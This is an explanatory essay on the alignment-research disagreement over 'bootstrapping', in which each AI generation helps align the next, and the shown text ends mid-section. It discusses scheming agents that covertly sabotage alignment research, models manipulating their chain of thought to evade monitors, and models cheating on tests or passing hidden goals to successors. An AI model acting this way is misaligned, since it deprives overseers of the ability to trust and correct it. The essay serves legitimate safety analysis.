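# Why alignment researchers disagree about bootstrapping, and how the disagreement could be resolved

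## What bootstrapping means and why it cannot yet be tested

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, even when no one can check the systems' work. Developers align today's language models largely through feedback. People, or other models following written guidelines, grade a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that earn good grades. This depends on graders who can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, says that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so current alignment techniques will not scale to such systems.

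Bootstrapping is a proposal to use each generation of AI systems to do the alignment research needed for the next, so that human researchers would not have to work out in advance how to align a vastly superhuman system. Researchers also call this automated or AI-assisted alignment. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that an advanced system is safe, describes a process in which weaker systems that people already trust help to develop stronger ones. The steps in this process are small enough that people never rely on a system for tasks radically different from those they tested it on.

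Speed is another motive. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and set off a feedback loop in which better systems produce better systems ever faster. People would then have very little time to notice a problem and react. Safety would probably fall behind if only humans worked on it while machines worked on capability, so Shah and colleagues conclude that AI must speed up safety work too.

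### The loop, step by step

The most exact description of the loop comes from critics of the plan. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, treat AI development as a numbered sequence of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent is more capable than the one before. A single round goes like this:

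1. Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, study how to align Agent N+1.
2. They combine their findings into an overall safety assessment of Agent N+1.
3. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the research workforce.
4. The round begins again with Agent N+1 in the place of Agent N, and the humans hand over a larger share of the work.

The safety assessment is the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given the evidence. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. An agent that occasionally games a test to get a better score is not a schemer on that ground alone. The probability must be both high and calibrated, meaning that if developers made many assessments of 95%, about 95 in 100 should turn out right. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people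 will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

The handover in step 4 is gradual. Early on, the agents run experiments, build test environments and watch other models for bad behaviour, while humans choose the goals and put the assessment together. Later the agents propose new lines of research and new measures of success, and draft the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare humans at that stage to a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. In the last stage, which Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors and also make the strategic decisions.

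Even a small chance of failure in each generation compounds over the sequence. The probability that no agent is scheming equals the probability that Agent 0 is not, multiplied by the probability that Agent 1 is not given that Agent 0 is not, and so on. If Agent 0 is not scheming and each of the next ten generations has a 99% chance of not scheming given that its predecessors are not, the chance that none of them schemes is about 90%. At 95% per generation, it falls to about 60%. An essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, describes the hope that sufficiently aligned and wise early agents might make their successors more so, which would shrink the chance of failure from one generation to the next. Its author is fairly confident that something like this is real but finds it unclear how it works and how hard it is to achieve.

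### What the loop takes for granted

The loop must start with an Agent 0 that is not scheming. An agent with a hidden objective could covertly sabotage the research meant to keep its successors in check, and every later assessment would then depend on that sabotaged research. Humans have to establish that Agent 0 is not scheming without help from an AI system they already trust.

At least one tool for checking whether a model is aligned is getting weaker. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intent. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls this the company's primary bet for checking whether alignment training has worked, but reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing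 any reasoning down.

The loop also requires each step in capability to be small enough that Agent N can do the research needed to align Agent N+1. Shah and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, which they call approximate continuity. It holds that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. A single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete would break their approach, because developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. The assumption does not limit how quickly the steps follow one another. Ten small steps in ten weeks would satisfy it, even if the people reviewing the assessments could hardly keep up.

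If Agent 0 is scheming, the plan can fail through sabotage. If a step is too large, Agent N and its human colleagues may be unable to align Agent N+1, but they at least know that they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about unnoticed errors in research by agents that are not scheming. Such errors could occur even if both assumptions held.

### The laboratories' plans

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to pursue bootstrapping. Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, and Leike, the head of alignment, were to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date. As part of its plan for the first automated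 researcher, the team planned to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its own checks caught them.

The team lasted about ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other and OpenAI then disbanded the team, moving the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. According to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to the promised computing power, and OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One of them said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. The episode is weak evidence about whether bootstrapping works, since the team never got as far as building its automated researcher. It is better evidence about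 whether a company with products to launch will give such a plan the resources it needs.

OpenAI continued to pursue the idea after the team ended. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system can also be an alignment researcher. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but very little of their output was high-level planning, which resembles the early stage of the loop. Pachocki wants the increasingly automated research process to produce new alignment methods and to build up the safety argument for each more capable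 system. OpenAI also says that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI systems that improve themselves without human help, and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has moved in the same direction. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) opens with the question of whether language models could help to align themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that, once Claude is better at alignment research than the best humans, the company might want it to align its stronger successors directly. Anthropic sounds much less sure in *When AI builds itself*, which describes how much of the company's development work Claude now does (more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026). Anthropic writes there that it is "least certain about" how the alignment problem gets solved if AI systems come to build their successors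 entirely on their own. Models might discover solutions that humans have missed, but the misalignment that occasionally shows in today's models might also compound from one generation to the next.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind contrast their approach with OpenAI's. They want to automate alignment research where feasible to speed it up, but automation is not their primary aim. They still expect to need AI systems to help oversee other AI systems once human overseers can no longer manage alone. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a change in practice since then. Their team used to avoid working on the current needs of Gemini, Google's family of models, because these seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now works on aligning current models, partly to prepare for the possibility that near-future Gemini models will drive AI research themselves.

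### Why the key evidence is missing

Bootstrapping matters most for systems that surpass their human overseers at research as a whole, and nobody can experiment on such systems yet. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, where the risk is low and people can judge the result. Misalignment in these weaker models is often easy to catch, because their intentions tend to be explicit in their reasoning or their deception tends to be obvious.

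Researchers therefore use stand-ins. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, a weak model stood in for human supervisors and a stronger one for a future superhuman system. A method that worked very well on two small models then brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to a full-scale Claude model. Anthropic suspects this is because the trial was an early one that tested only one method with a simple way of scoring. Whatever the reason, good results on today's models may also fail to carry over to superhuman ones, since the gap between them is wider than the gap in that experiment.

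A good theory could let researchers judge the plan in advance, as engineers can judge whether a bridge is safe before anyone drives across it. Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning one that predicts how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If that is right, they may have to carry out the plan to get the knowledge they need to judge it in advance. Anthropic similarly said in 2025 that researchers are unlikely to understand misalignment well enough in the short term to predict reliably whether a given attempt at alignment will succeed.

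People deal with most new technologies by waiting to see what happens. Shah and colleagues call this "observe and mitigate" and think it is right for most risks, but not for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They cite as a precedent the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation. Early precautions also carry risk, because they rest on thin evidence and may turn out to be useless or harmful. Shah and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. Capabilities researchers face it to a lesser degree, because they can train a model, measure it on a benchmark, correct its mistakes and try again. An alignment team may not get another try if it wrongly approves a dangerous system.

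Good behaviour before deployment is also weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. Evidence distinguishes two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other, and a scheming agent that recognises a test has every reason to pass it. Suppose an aligned agent passes a certain test 99% of the time and a schemer passes it 90% of the time. Someone who started at even odds should, after seeing a pass, think there is about a 52% chance that the agent is aligned. Passing a test that schemers usually fail would be much stronger evidence, but researchers would need experience with capable schemers to know which tests those are.

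Indirect evidence is still possible. Under approximate continuity, developers can retest their methods at every step and catch a false assumption when it first begins to matter. Shah and Farquhar think current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research that progress made now has a good chance of carrying over directly. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how far success with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones.

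### Degrees of belief, cruxes and conditional forecasts

When no decisive test is available, people can still say how likely they think something is. Such a probability is a degree of belief rather than a measure of how often the event has happened before, since the event may be possible only once.

Suppose Anna and Ben want to buy an old house and disagree about whether it will need a major repair within five years. Anna puts the probability at 70%, Ben at 20%. They could argue about old houses for a long time. It is more useful to ask each of them what the probability would be if a surveyor found damp in the foundations, and what it would be if the surveyor found none. The answers are conditional forecasts: probabilities for one event on the assumption that another has happened. Both say 90% with damp and 10% without. Their real disagreement is about the damp, which Anna thinks 75% likely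 and Ben 12.5% likely. Each overall figure follows from these numbers:

- Anna: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%
- Ben: 0.125 × 90% + 0.875 × 10% = 20%

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger matter. Whether the foundations are damp is a crux for both Anna and Ben, and a survey would bring them into complete agreement whatever it found. The colour of the kitchen is not a crux, because neither forecast depends on it. If Ben thought damp foundations were harmless, and said 20% with or without damp, the survey could change Anna's forecast but not his.

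For bootstrapping, the larger question is whether the plan will work well enough. From here on, an optimist is someone who thinks it probably will, and a pessimist is someone who thinks it probably will not. A possible crux is whether alignment methods found by a weaker agent keep working on much stronger agents. Good cruxes are harder to find here than in the house example, because the most informative test may be possible only after committing to the plan.

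A dispute about bootstrapping is also narrower than a dispute about AI risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Because of that assumption, the forecast leaves out anything bootstrapping might add, so someone could share Dalrymple's low figure and still expect bootstrapping to fail. A person who trusts the method could also fear catastrophe from people who deliberately misuse AI or from companies that race each other.

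Even the narrower question has two parts: whether developers will make a serious attempt at bootstrapping, and whether one would succeed. After Superalignment, a researcher might reasonably give low odds on the first and high odds on the second. Anyone who asks researchers how likely bootstrapping is to work therefore has to specify whether to assume a serious attempt.

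## What optimists and pessimists have said since 2022

In 2022 an interviewer asked several alignment researchers whether AI systems could safely take over their work, and published summaries of five answers. The interviewer described three levels of automation. At the first, tools help human researchers work faster. At the second, AI systems contribute original ideas, and at the third, they align their own successors. The interviewer placed that year's language models at the first level. They could complete code well but were poor at summarising or explaining complex ideas. One of the main disputes was whether a system able to contribute original ideas would already be dangerous.

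Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about superintelligence, argued that an AI system that solves the hard parts of alignment must understand how to control minds in a way that people do not. That takes more powerful thinking than most engineering, and the same ability would serve many dangerous ends, just as nobody can teach a system to drive blue cars without also enabling it to drive red ones. Soares also argued that complete, working solutions are a tiny fraction of what such a system might produce. Getting a dangerous system to produce one is the alignment problem itself, so bootstrapping would not make the job easier. Soares accepted that models could help with brainstorming and code, but did not think the difficulty lay there. Soares had not reviewed this summary, so some details may be wrong.

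John Wentworth, an independent researcher, knew of one approach that was safe in theory, which was to simulate human alignment researchers. A developer might train a model on everything the researcher Paul Christiano has written and ask it for a Christiano post from 2040, hoping for one from a world where researchers had time to finish their work. But the model would have to predict work far from anything in its training data. And if its evidence suggested that a misaligned AI would be in control by 2040, its most accurate prediction would be a fake post written by that AI.

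Wentworth described the general problem using optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a process has to search for an outcome that would otherwise be unlikely. Each doubling of the outcome's probability counts as one bit. If people already have a 50% chance of solving alignment in time, they need one bit to reach 100%, but if their chance is one in a million they need about 20 bits, and a search that hard is much more dangerous. Nobody knows how close people are to solving alignment, so Wentworth wanted human researchers to close as much of the gap as they could themselves.

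The other three were more hopeful. Evan Hubinger, who reviewed the summary of his views, took GPT-3 as evidence that an intelligent system need not be an agent with its own goals. He thought a powerful model that only predicts text could produce alignment research safely. The hard part, in his view, is making sure the model is only a predictor, since training might produce a system that just behaves like one. Ethan Perez, who also reviewed his summary, saw no clear reason why useful alignment work should require a level of intelligence that leads to misalignment. He noted that the models of 2022 could talk competently about deception without being deceptive. He wanted researchers to build tools early so that they could plug in more powerful models later.

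Richard Ngo edited and endorsed his summary. He called the use of AI to align future AI "less of a plan than a description of the default path", because people will probably reach superintelligence with a lot of AI help. He was uncertain how dangerous the first systems capable of superhuman alignment research would be, but tended to think they would seek power significantly less than humans do. He considered ordinary alignment research the best preparation, because it builds the foundation that people can later automate.

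According to the interviewer, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the institute, were quite confident that a system becomes intelligent enough to be useful only after it is misaligned, while most other people were less sure. The interviewer regretted not asking for numbers, especially how large a speed-up each person thought possible. Without them, it is hard to tell how far apart Perez and Ngo were, or whether anyone has changed their mind in the four years since.

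### How automation could fail

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith identifies where the plan could fail. He adopts a milestone that Leike proposed in 2022, the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is an AI system that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People may still supervise it.

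Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for humans alone to align a superintelligence, but now considers that the wrong question. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, and weaker systems probably would too, so building an MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence and may be much easier. Humans might therefore be able to align a superintelligence with an MVP's help even if they couldn't do it alone.

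There are two main ways to fail, each with several causes:

- Developers never get an alignment MVP.
  - Their systems are not capable enough. Carlsmith expects this obstacle to disappear before the greatest danger arrives, since a system able to break free of human control could probably also do expert-level alignment research.
  - Their systems are capable but scheming, and sabotage the research or hold back their best work.
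  - Their systems are capable and not scheming, but developers cannot get good research out of them. They may lack examples to train on, put too little effort into this particular task, or be unable to evaluate the results.
- Developers get an alignment MVP and it is not enough.
  - No amount of expert-level research would solve the problem.
  - The research would have been enough, but developers ran out of time or gave it too little computing power, money or staff.

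Examples are scarce. One reader of the 2022 interviews estimated that everything ever written on alignment totals about 100 million tokens (word fragments). Only a small part of that consists of clear and correct solutions.

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but he also finds it worryingly plausible that they will fail in any of several ways. His view is consistent with a wide range of probabilities of success, a problem the 2022 interviewer also encountered.

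### Can people check the output?

Training on human judgements rewards whatever looks promising to the reviewer, including strategies that fool the reviewer. A participant in an early discussion of Leike's milestone, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, called this the main problem with the idea.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) argues that outsourcing can go wrong even if the AI does not try to deceive anyone. He compares the developers to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink, and who knows too little to see that the request makes no sense. People who cannot solve alignment themselves likewise do not know what to ask for, and they cannot reliably tell an expert answer from a confident wrong one. They may not notice that they have failed, in which case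 they cannot improve by trial and error. Wentworth wants human researchers to become more expert in aligning systems much smarter than themselves, and he thinks even partial progress would help a good deal.

A reviewer of the essay objected that understanding a good idea is easier than coming up with it. Otherwise, someone who had really solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution, which does not seem to be the case. The reviewer thought developers could benefit from the approach if they moved one step at a time and had strong safeguards against deception. But nobody yet knows how to build those safeguards, and a reckless company might follow reckless advice from its own AI.

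Pessimists now call the output they fear "slop", meaning work whose faults are so subtle that it is hard to tell from good work. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) reports that Wentworth expects catastrophe to typically result from slop rather than scheming.

Clymer (2025) offers a way around the problem in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*. Graders would score an agent on how it responds to evidence and whether it spots the important uncertainties, not on whether they agree with its conclusions. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Developers would train several such agents under slightly different conditions and have them research and debate the questions that matter, such as whether to deploy a model. To test whether the training worked, developers could withhold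 everything published after 2020 and check whether the agents rediscover the main results. The agents would only have to reach better conclusions than people would without them.

Clymer says the proposal assumes that the agents are not badly misaligned at the start and do not become so as their research gets harder. He adds that developers still need research advances to establish this. The test with withheld results would show that agents can find things out, but it would be weaker evidence that they report honestly on questions whose answers nobody knows.

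For Carlsmith, how well people can check research depends on what kind it is:

- **Work with a measurable score.** Researchers try to move a number, such as how often a model cheats on coding tests. This is the easiest kind to check, though a system may find ways to raise the score without doing what its developers wanted.
- **Work like ordinary science.** Researchers design experiments, interpret the results and predict what further experiments will find. This takes judgement, but people have a good record of evaluating such work in physics and biology. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research here.
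- **Conceptual work.** Neither experiments nor formal proofs settle the matter in time, so people can only think and argue about it. Examples are overall strategies, models of how AI could become dangerous, and the final argument that a system is safe. In philosophy and futurism, which have the same difficulty, experts go on disagreeing for a very long time.

Carlsmith wants to start by automating the first two kinds and use the results to get better at checking the third. Automated researchers could run many experiments on methods that help people judge difficult work, and on tools for reading a model's internal workings. These tools matter because people rarely judge research by its content alone. They also know something about how it was produced, for instance that a colleague was honestly trying to get it right, and they have much less evidence of that kind about an AI system.

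A critic replied that ordinary science already depends on conceptual thinking. For example, published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals range from about 1 millisecond to about 10, and repeating the experiments would confirm both figures. The critic argued that the shorter one actually measures how quickly the chemical clears from the gap between the cells, and that someone has to think of this explanation. Carlsmith answered that people could test the explanation once an AI system proposed it, so it would not count as conceptual work in the sense that matters here. By the same standard, Einstein's theory of relativity was not conceptual work either, because its predictions could be tested. The critic responded that people can usually check a missing idea once a system points it out, but they cannot confirm a system's report that nothing is missing.

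This last point seems to hold despite Carlsmith's answer. A safety assessment has to cover dangers nobody has thought of, so it depends on the kind of report that people cannot confirm.

Leike (2026), now at Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. He expects people to be able to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher, since alignment research is their own field. He concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear success criteria and which people misjudge in systematic ways. Alignment research as a whole is such a task, but many parts of it have measurable goals, and Leike thinks those parts may be enough to start with. He wrote this in January 2026, before the August experiment in which Anthropic had Claude autonomously train other models to do better on public alignment benchmarks.

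Jacob Pfau, commenting on Leike's essay, argued that human science is reliable because different groups make different mistakes and correct one another. Copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, would tend to make the same mistakes. Those mistakes would also be hard to isolate, because every stage of research involves small judgements, down to the choice of what to plot. Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but he expected people to keep checking the important results for some time, so they could find such errors and correct for them. He thought most of the small judgements did not matter much. Bowkis and colleagues later examined in detail how well people could still find and correct errors once machines produce most of the research.

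### How much new insight is needed?

If alignment mostly needs more experiments like those researchers already run, AI systems could help a lot without having deep ideas. In the discussion of Clymer's essay, one participant estimated that cheap, fast systems that could do week-long machine learning tasks on their own could speed up safety work by a factor of five to ten, even if they had no interesting ideas. Another replied that this would require such tasks to make up more than 90% of the work.

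This reply rests on simple arithmetic. If AI systems do a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. AI systems must therefore do 80% of the work for a fivefold speed-up and 90% for a tenfold one. People also lose time explaining tasks to the systems and correcting their mistakes, so the required share is even higher. The critic thought the real work was for a person to deeply understand intelligence and agency, and that little of it would consist of week-long machine learning tasks.

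Leike reports that decisions based on research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, take up only a very small part of his team's time. By early 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts that the team searches for bad behaviour. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike suggests that if models never acquire good taste, they could try many ideas, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones several times. These figures describe the team's current research. Someone who agrees with Soares would say that the team is mostly doing the wrong work, and would not be impressed that it can do the same kind of work faster.

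Carlsmith takes a middle position. He expects that getting all the way to superintelligence will require conceptual advances that nobody can test in advance, but he is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP will not. Arguing that the MVP is safe would still take some conceptual work, but perhaps humans could do that much on their own. He finds that some people in the field think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters, while others consider it irrelevant.

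Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides alignment work differently. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, given some idea of what to aim for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training, and is closer to engineering than to science.

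Cotton-Barratt differs from Carlsmith most importantly in counting benchmark design as conceptual work, because there is no clear signal of what would be progress. Designing a good benchmark is currently often the hardest part of an empirical project. On this view, an AI system that raises a benchmark score has automated empirical research, but people still have to judge whether the benchmark measures alignment. Two researchers could therefore agree on everything such a system can do and still disagree about whether it has automated alignment research.

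The division also affects what to do next. Cotton-Barratt sees little need to hurry the automation of empirical work, because it requires nearly the same abilities as automating AI research in general, which companies are pursuing anyway. It would help more to specify better what the experiments should measure, and to automate conceptual research if possible, although this carries its own risks. In direct work, a system that already cares about being aligned might take part in its own training and reflect on how to change. It would then apply its full intelligence to alignment, but developers would have to be confident that its intentions were good enough at the start.

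### Does useful ability come before dangerous goals?

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem and, if honest, would admit it. An AI that could solve it, they say, would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and nobody could trust such an AI before solving the problem. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a critical reply, quotes the passage containing this argument.

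The reply argues that developers could do without a genius if they had agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert about a year. Developers could run thousands of copies at high speed. Ten thousand copies at ten times human speed would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year, although research that has to happen in sequence would gain less. The agents' first job would be to build a slightly more capable successor that people can trust with two-year tasks. A one-year agent could judge two-year work with help from many other one-year agents, or by asking the successor to forecast past events whose outcomes the agent knows and the successor does not.

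One critic answered that the plan's first step assumes an agent that people can already trust with alignment research, which is what the plan is meant to deliver. Models still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where cheating is comparatively easy to detect. Nobody has an equally good way to check whether a change to an AI system makes it more obedient or just better at evading oversight. The reply's author considers scheming by default and its opposite both possible, and sees no reason to be confident of either.

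The same critic used a puzzle to explain why pessimists are not moved by "it could go either way". The puzzle is to find the last digit of 139!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139. Someone who has not thought about it might give each digit the same probability, but one of the factors is 10, so the last digit must be 0. The critic suggested that Yudkowsky has found an argument about AI that is nearly as hard to forget once seen. The comparison describes the disagreement well but does little to settle it. Anyone can check the argument about 139! in seconds, but the argument about AI has been public for years and many researchers who know it well remain unconvinced.

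The two sides also interpret the good behaviour of current models differently. Leike was nervous in early 2025, when several models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful results) lied or cheated at high rates. During that year, Anthropic's models improved markedly in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the outcome. Simple changes to training reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour to essentially zero in those audits. Leike concludes that developers are close to building a human-level automated alignment researcher and can do it through small improvements to existing models. But he says that aligning systems whose actions people no longer understand is an unsolved problem.

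Hubinger also works at Anthropic, where he leads the team that stress-tests alignment, according to Transformer. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned. He thinks this is little evidence about the hard part, because people can still read what today's models do and see when something is wrong.

At the beginning of 2024 Hubinger had put numbers on three ways in which a model could acquire bad goals that catastrophically survive training:

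- *Learning to predict text produces a misaligned system by itself.* He gave this 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5% because larger models did not show the problem.
- *Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character that the model learned from its training text.* He gave this 10–15%. Researchers have seen it happen, but only in forms that are easy to spot.
- *Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, rewards seeking power and resources.* He gave this 20–25% and remains most concerned about it. Developers had done little such training when he wrote, so the good record of current models hardly bears on it.

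These figures do what the 2022 interviewer wished for. They show that evidence can move an expert, and which evidence did.

Hubinger calls it "a very good plan" to hand the hard problems to an automated alignment researcher, but he does not want human researchers to wait for one. He thinks people will probably still do much of the work when the hard problems arrive, and that aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of them. He also argues that people who have never worked on these problems could not tell a system what to do or judge how well it was doing, and that a race between companies might leave the automated researcher too little time to finish.

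One commenter thought even Hubinger was far too optimistic. Hubinger had written that he might trust the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after full reflection over those a median human would reach. The commenter estimated that Claude had come "not more than one millionth" of the way towards this. When someone asked why, the commenter cited theoretical arguments about the preferences such a system would have if it had many more options, so Claude's behaviour could not have changed the estimate much.

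*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a third position. It also rejects the view that alignment is already good enough for AI systems to take over the work from here, but for practical reasons. Models still cheat and can still be dishonest, clever attacks still get around their training, and they are far less reliable than high-stakes uses demand. So someone can doubt that the loop is ready to start without accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's theory.

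### Does alignment carry over to the next generation?

In a reply to Hubinger's essay, the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that bootstrapping works because an aligned Agent N can monitor Agent N+1, which is only slightly smarter and, for most of its training, less capable than Agent N. In his view, developers can therefore instil good values early and then only need to preserve them. They can also learn from failures, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over the world.

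Hubinger agreed with the last point but thought it missed the danger. A misaligned model that sabotages alignment research could pass its own goals on to its successor and leave any takeover to later generations. It may only need to tamper with a few experiments in ways that take little reasoning, so people reading its chain of thought might find nothing. Garriga-Alonso expected such sabotage to show up in the chain of thought or in the model's internal states, and accepted that it would count against his view if it did not.

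They also disagreed about whether the steps between generations are growing. Hubinger pointed to measurements by the research organisation METR, which show that the length of task AI systems can complete is doubling steadily. If successive models can handle tasks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, the gap between neighbours grows from 2 hours to 4 and then 8, but each model handles tasks twice as long as the last. Hubinger stressed the growing gap. Garriga-Alonso compared intelligence to loudness, which people perceive as rising evenly when sound pressure is repeatedly multiplied by the same factor.

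Another commenter noted that an index combining many benchmarks had been rising in a straight line, and thought the gaps were roughly constant for now. All three could accept the same measurements. They lack a measure of how hard it is for one model to oversee the next, since neither hours nor benchmark points measure that directly.

Garriga-Alonso's best direct evidence was an experiment in which non-experts, helped by an imperfect AI system, answered questions better than either did alone. Critics attributed the result to people and models knowing different things at the time, so that each could fill the other's gaps. In one of the two tasks, the model had read all of a long story and the people could not, but the people were better at interpreting the passages it showed them. The people's advantage would vanish once AI systems are better at everything. The experiment showed that weak overseers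 can get useful knowledge out of a model, which is encouraging for the first rounds of the loop but is only weak evidence about the later ones.

### Time and effort

AI systems may speed up alignment research, but not soon enough. Carlsmith considers shortages of time, staff and computing power extremely serious and has no clever answer to them. Companies would have to do the work and slow capabilities progress long enough to finish it. He expects economic pressure to solve some evaluation problems, since businesses also want AI systems that do good work in fields without clear scores, but those solutions may come too late. In a later discussion, he agreed it was very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

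Michael Dickens (2025), in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, doubts that companies would make the effort to bootstrap alignment. They assign most of their human researchers to capabilities and only a small share to alignment, and he expects them to assign human-level AI systems the same way. In his view, the leading company will have a rival a few months behind and will say that it cannot slow down. Companies might argue that the danger will be more obvious once human-level AI exists and that they will act differently then. Dickens would find this easier to believe if they already put safety first, and OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it promised supports his doubt. Even if companies carry out bootstrapping as their plans typically describe, he guesses the chance that humanity dies is greater than 50%.

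One reader questioned whether the split of resources is a crux. If a company keeps devoting 5% of its resources to alignment, AI will multiply the work that 5% can do, along with the company's other work. Alignment might even gain more if a shortage of computing power slows capabilities research more than alignment research. Whether 5% is enough depends on how hard alignment is compared with capabilities. The reader still thought that a pause of a few years at roughly human-level AI would massively improve the odds, but considered such a pause unlikely.

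### Six cruxes

These arguments raise six questions whose answers could change someone's mind about bootstrapping. Some are factual, and experiments or company records could narrow the disagreement. Others depend on how far to trust a theoretical argument about systems that nobody has built, and evidence from current models sways people on these only if they already think current models are relevant. The dispute about insight is partly about what "alignment research" means. Someone who takes it to mean running experiments and someone who takes it to mean understanding minds can give opposite answers while agreeing about what AI systems can do. To settle the dispute, they would first have to agree on a list of tasks.

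| Crux | Optimists' answer | Pessimists' answer | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI systems become useful for alignment research before they acquire dangerous goals? | Probably. Expert-level research does not require a genius, and current models behave fairly well. | No. A system able to solve the hard parts is already too dangerous to trust. | Mostly how far to trust theory |
| Can people check the output? | Yes for experiments, and these can improve the checking of everything else. | Not where it matters. People will miss subtle faults and ideas that are absent. | Facts, though the answer differs by type of research |
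| How much new conceptual insight does the plan need? | Little at first. More work of the present kind would get people to an automated researcher they can trust. | A great deal. Understanding intelligence and agency is most of the job. | Partly what "alignment research" means, partly trust in theory |
| Does alignment carry over from one generation to the next? | Yes. Each step is small, and the previous model helps to oversee it. | Not reliably. One misaligned model can corrupt its successors, and the steps may grow. | Facts for today's models, trust in theory for later ones |
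| Is there enough time? | Perhaps. Faster AI speeds up alignment research as well. | Probably not. Capabilities research may be easier to automate, and companies are racing. | Facts about relative speed |
| Will companies make a serious effort? | They have reason to, and a constant share of growing resources may be enough. | They will put most of their AI systems to work on capabilities, as they do with their staff. | Facts about how companies behave |

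## The 2026 experiments with automated alignment researchers

In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which agents built on its Claude models did alignment research with little human help. In both, the agents outscored human researchers on tasks with a numerical score. In May, Bowkis and colleagues argued that even honest agents could badly mislead their developers on tasks that have no score.

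### Weak models supervising stronger ones

In the April experiment (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for human supervisors. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a strong model then trains on those labels. The aim is for the strong model to perform much better than the weak one, ideally as well as if all the labels had been correct.

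The score is the "performance gap recovered":
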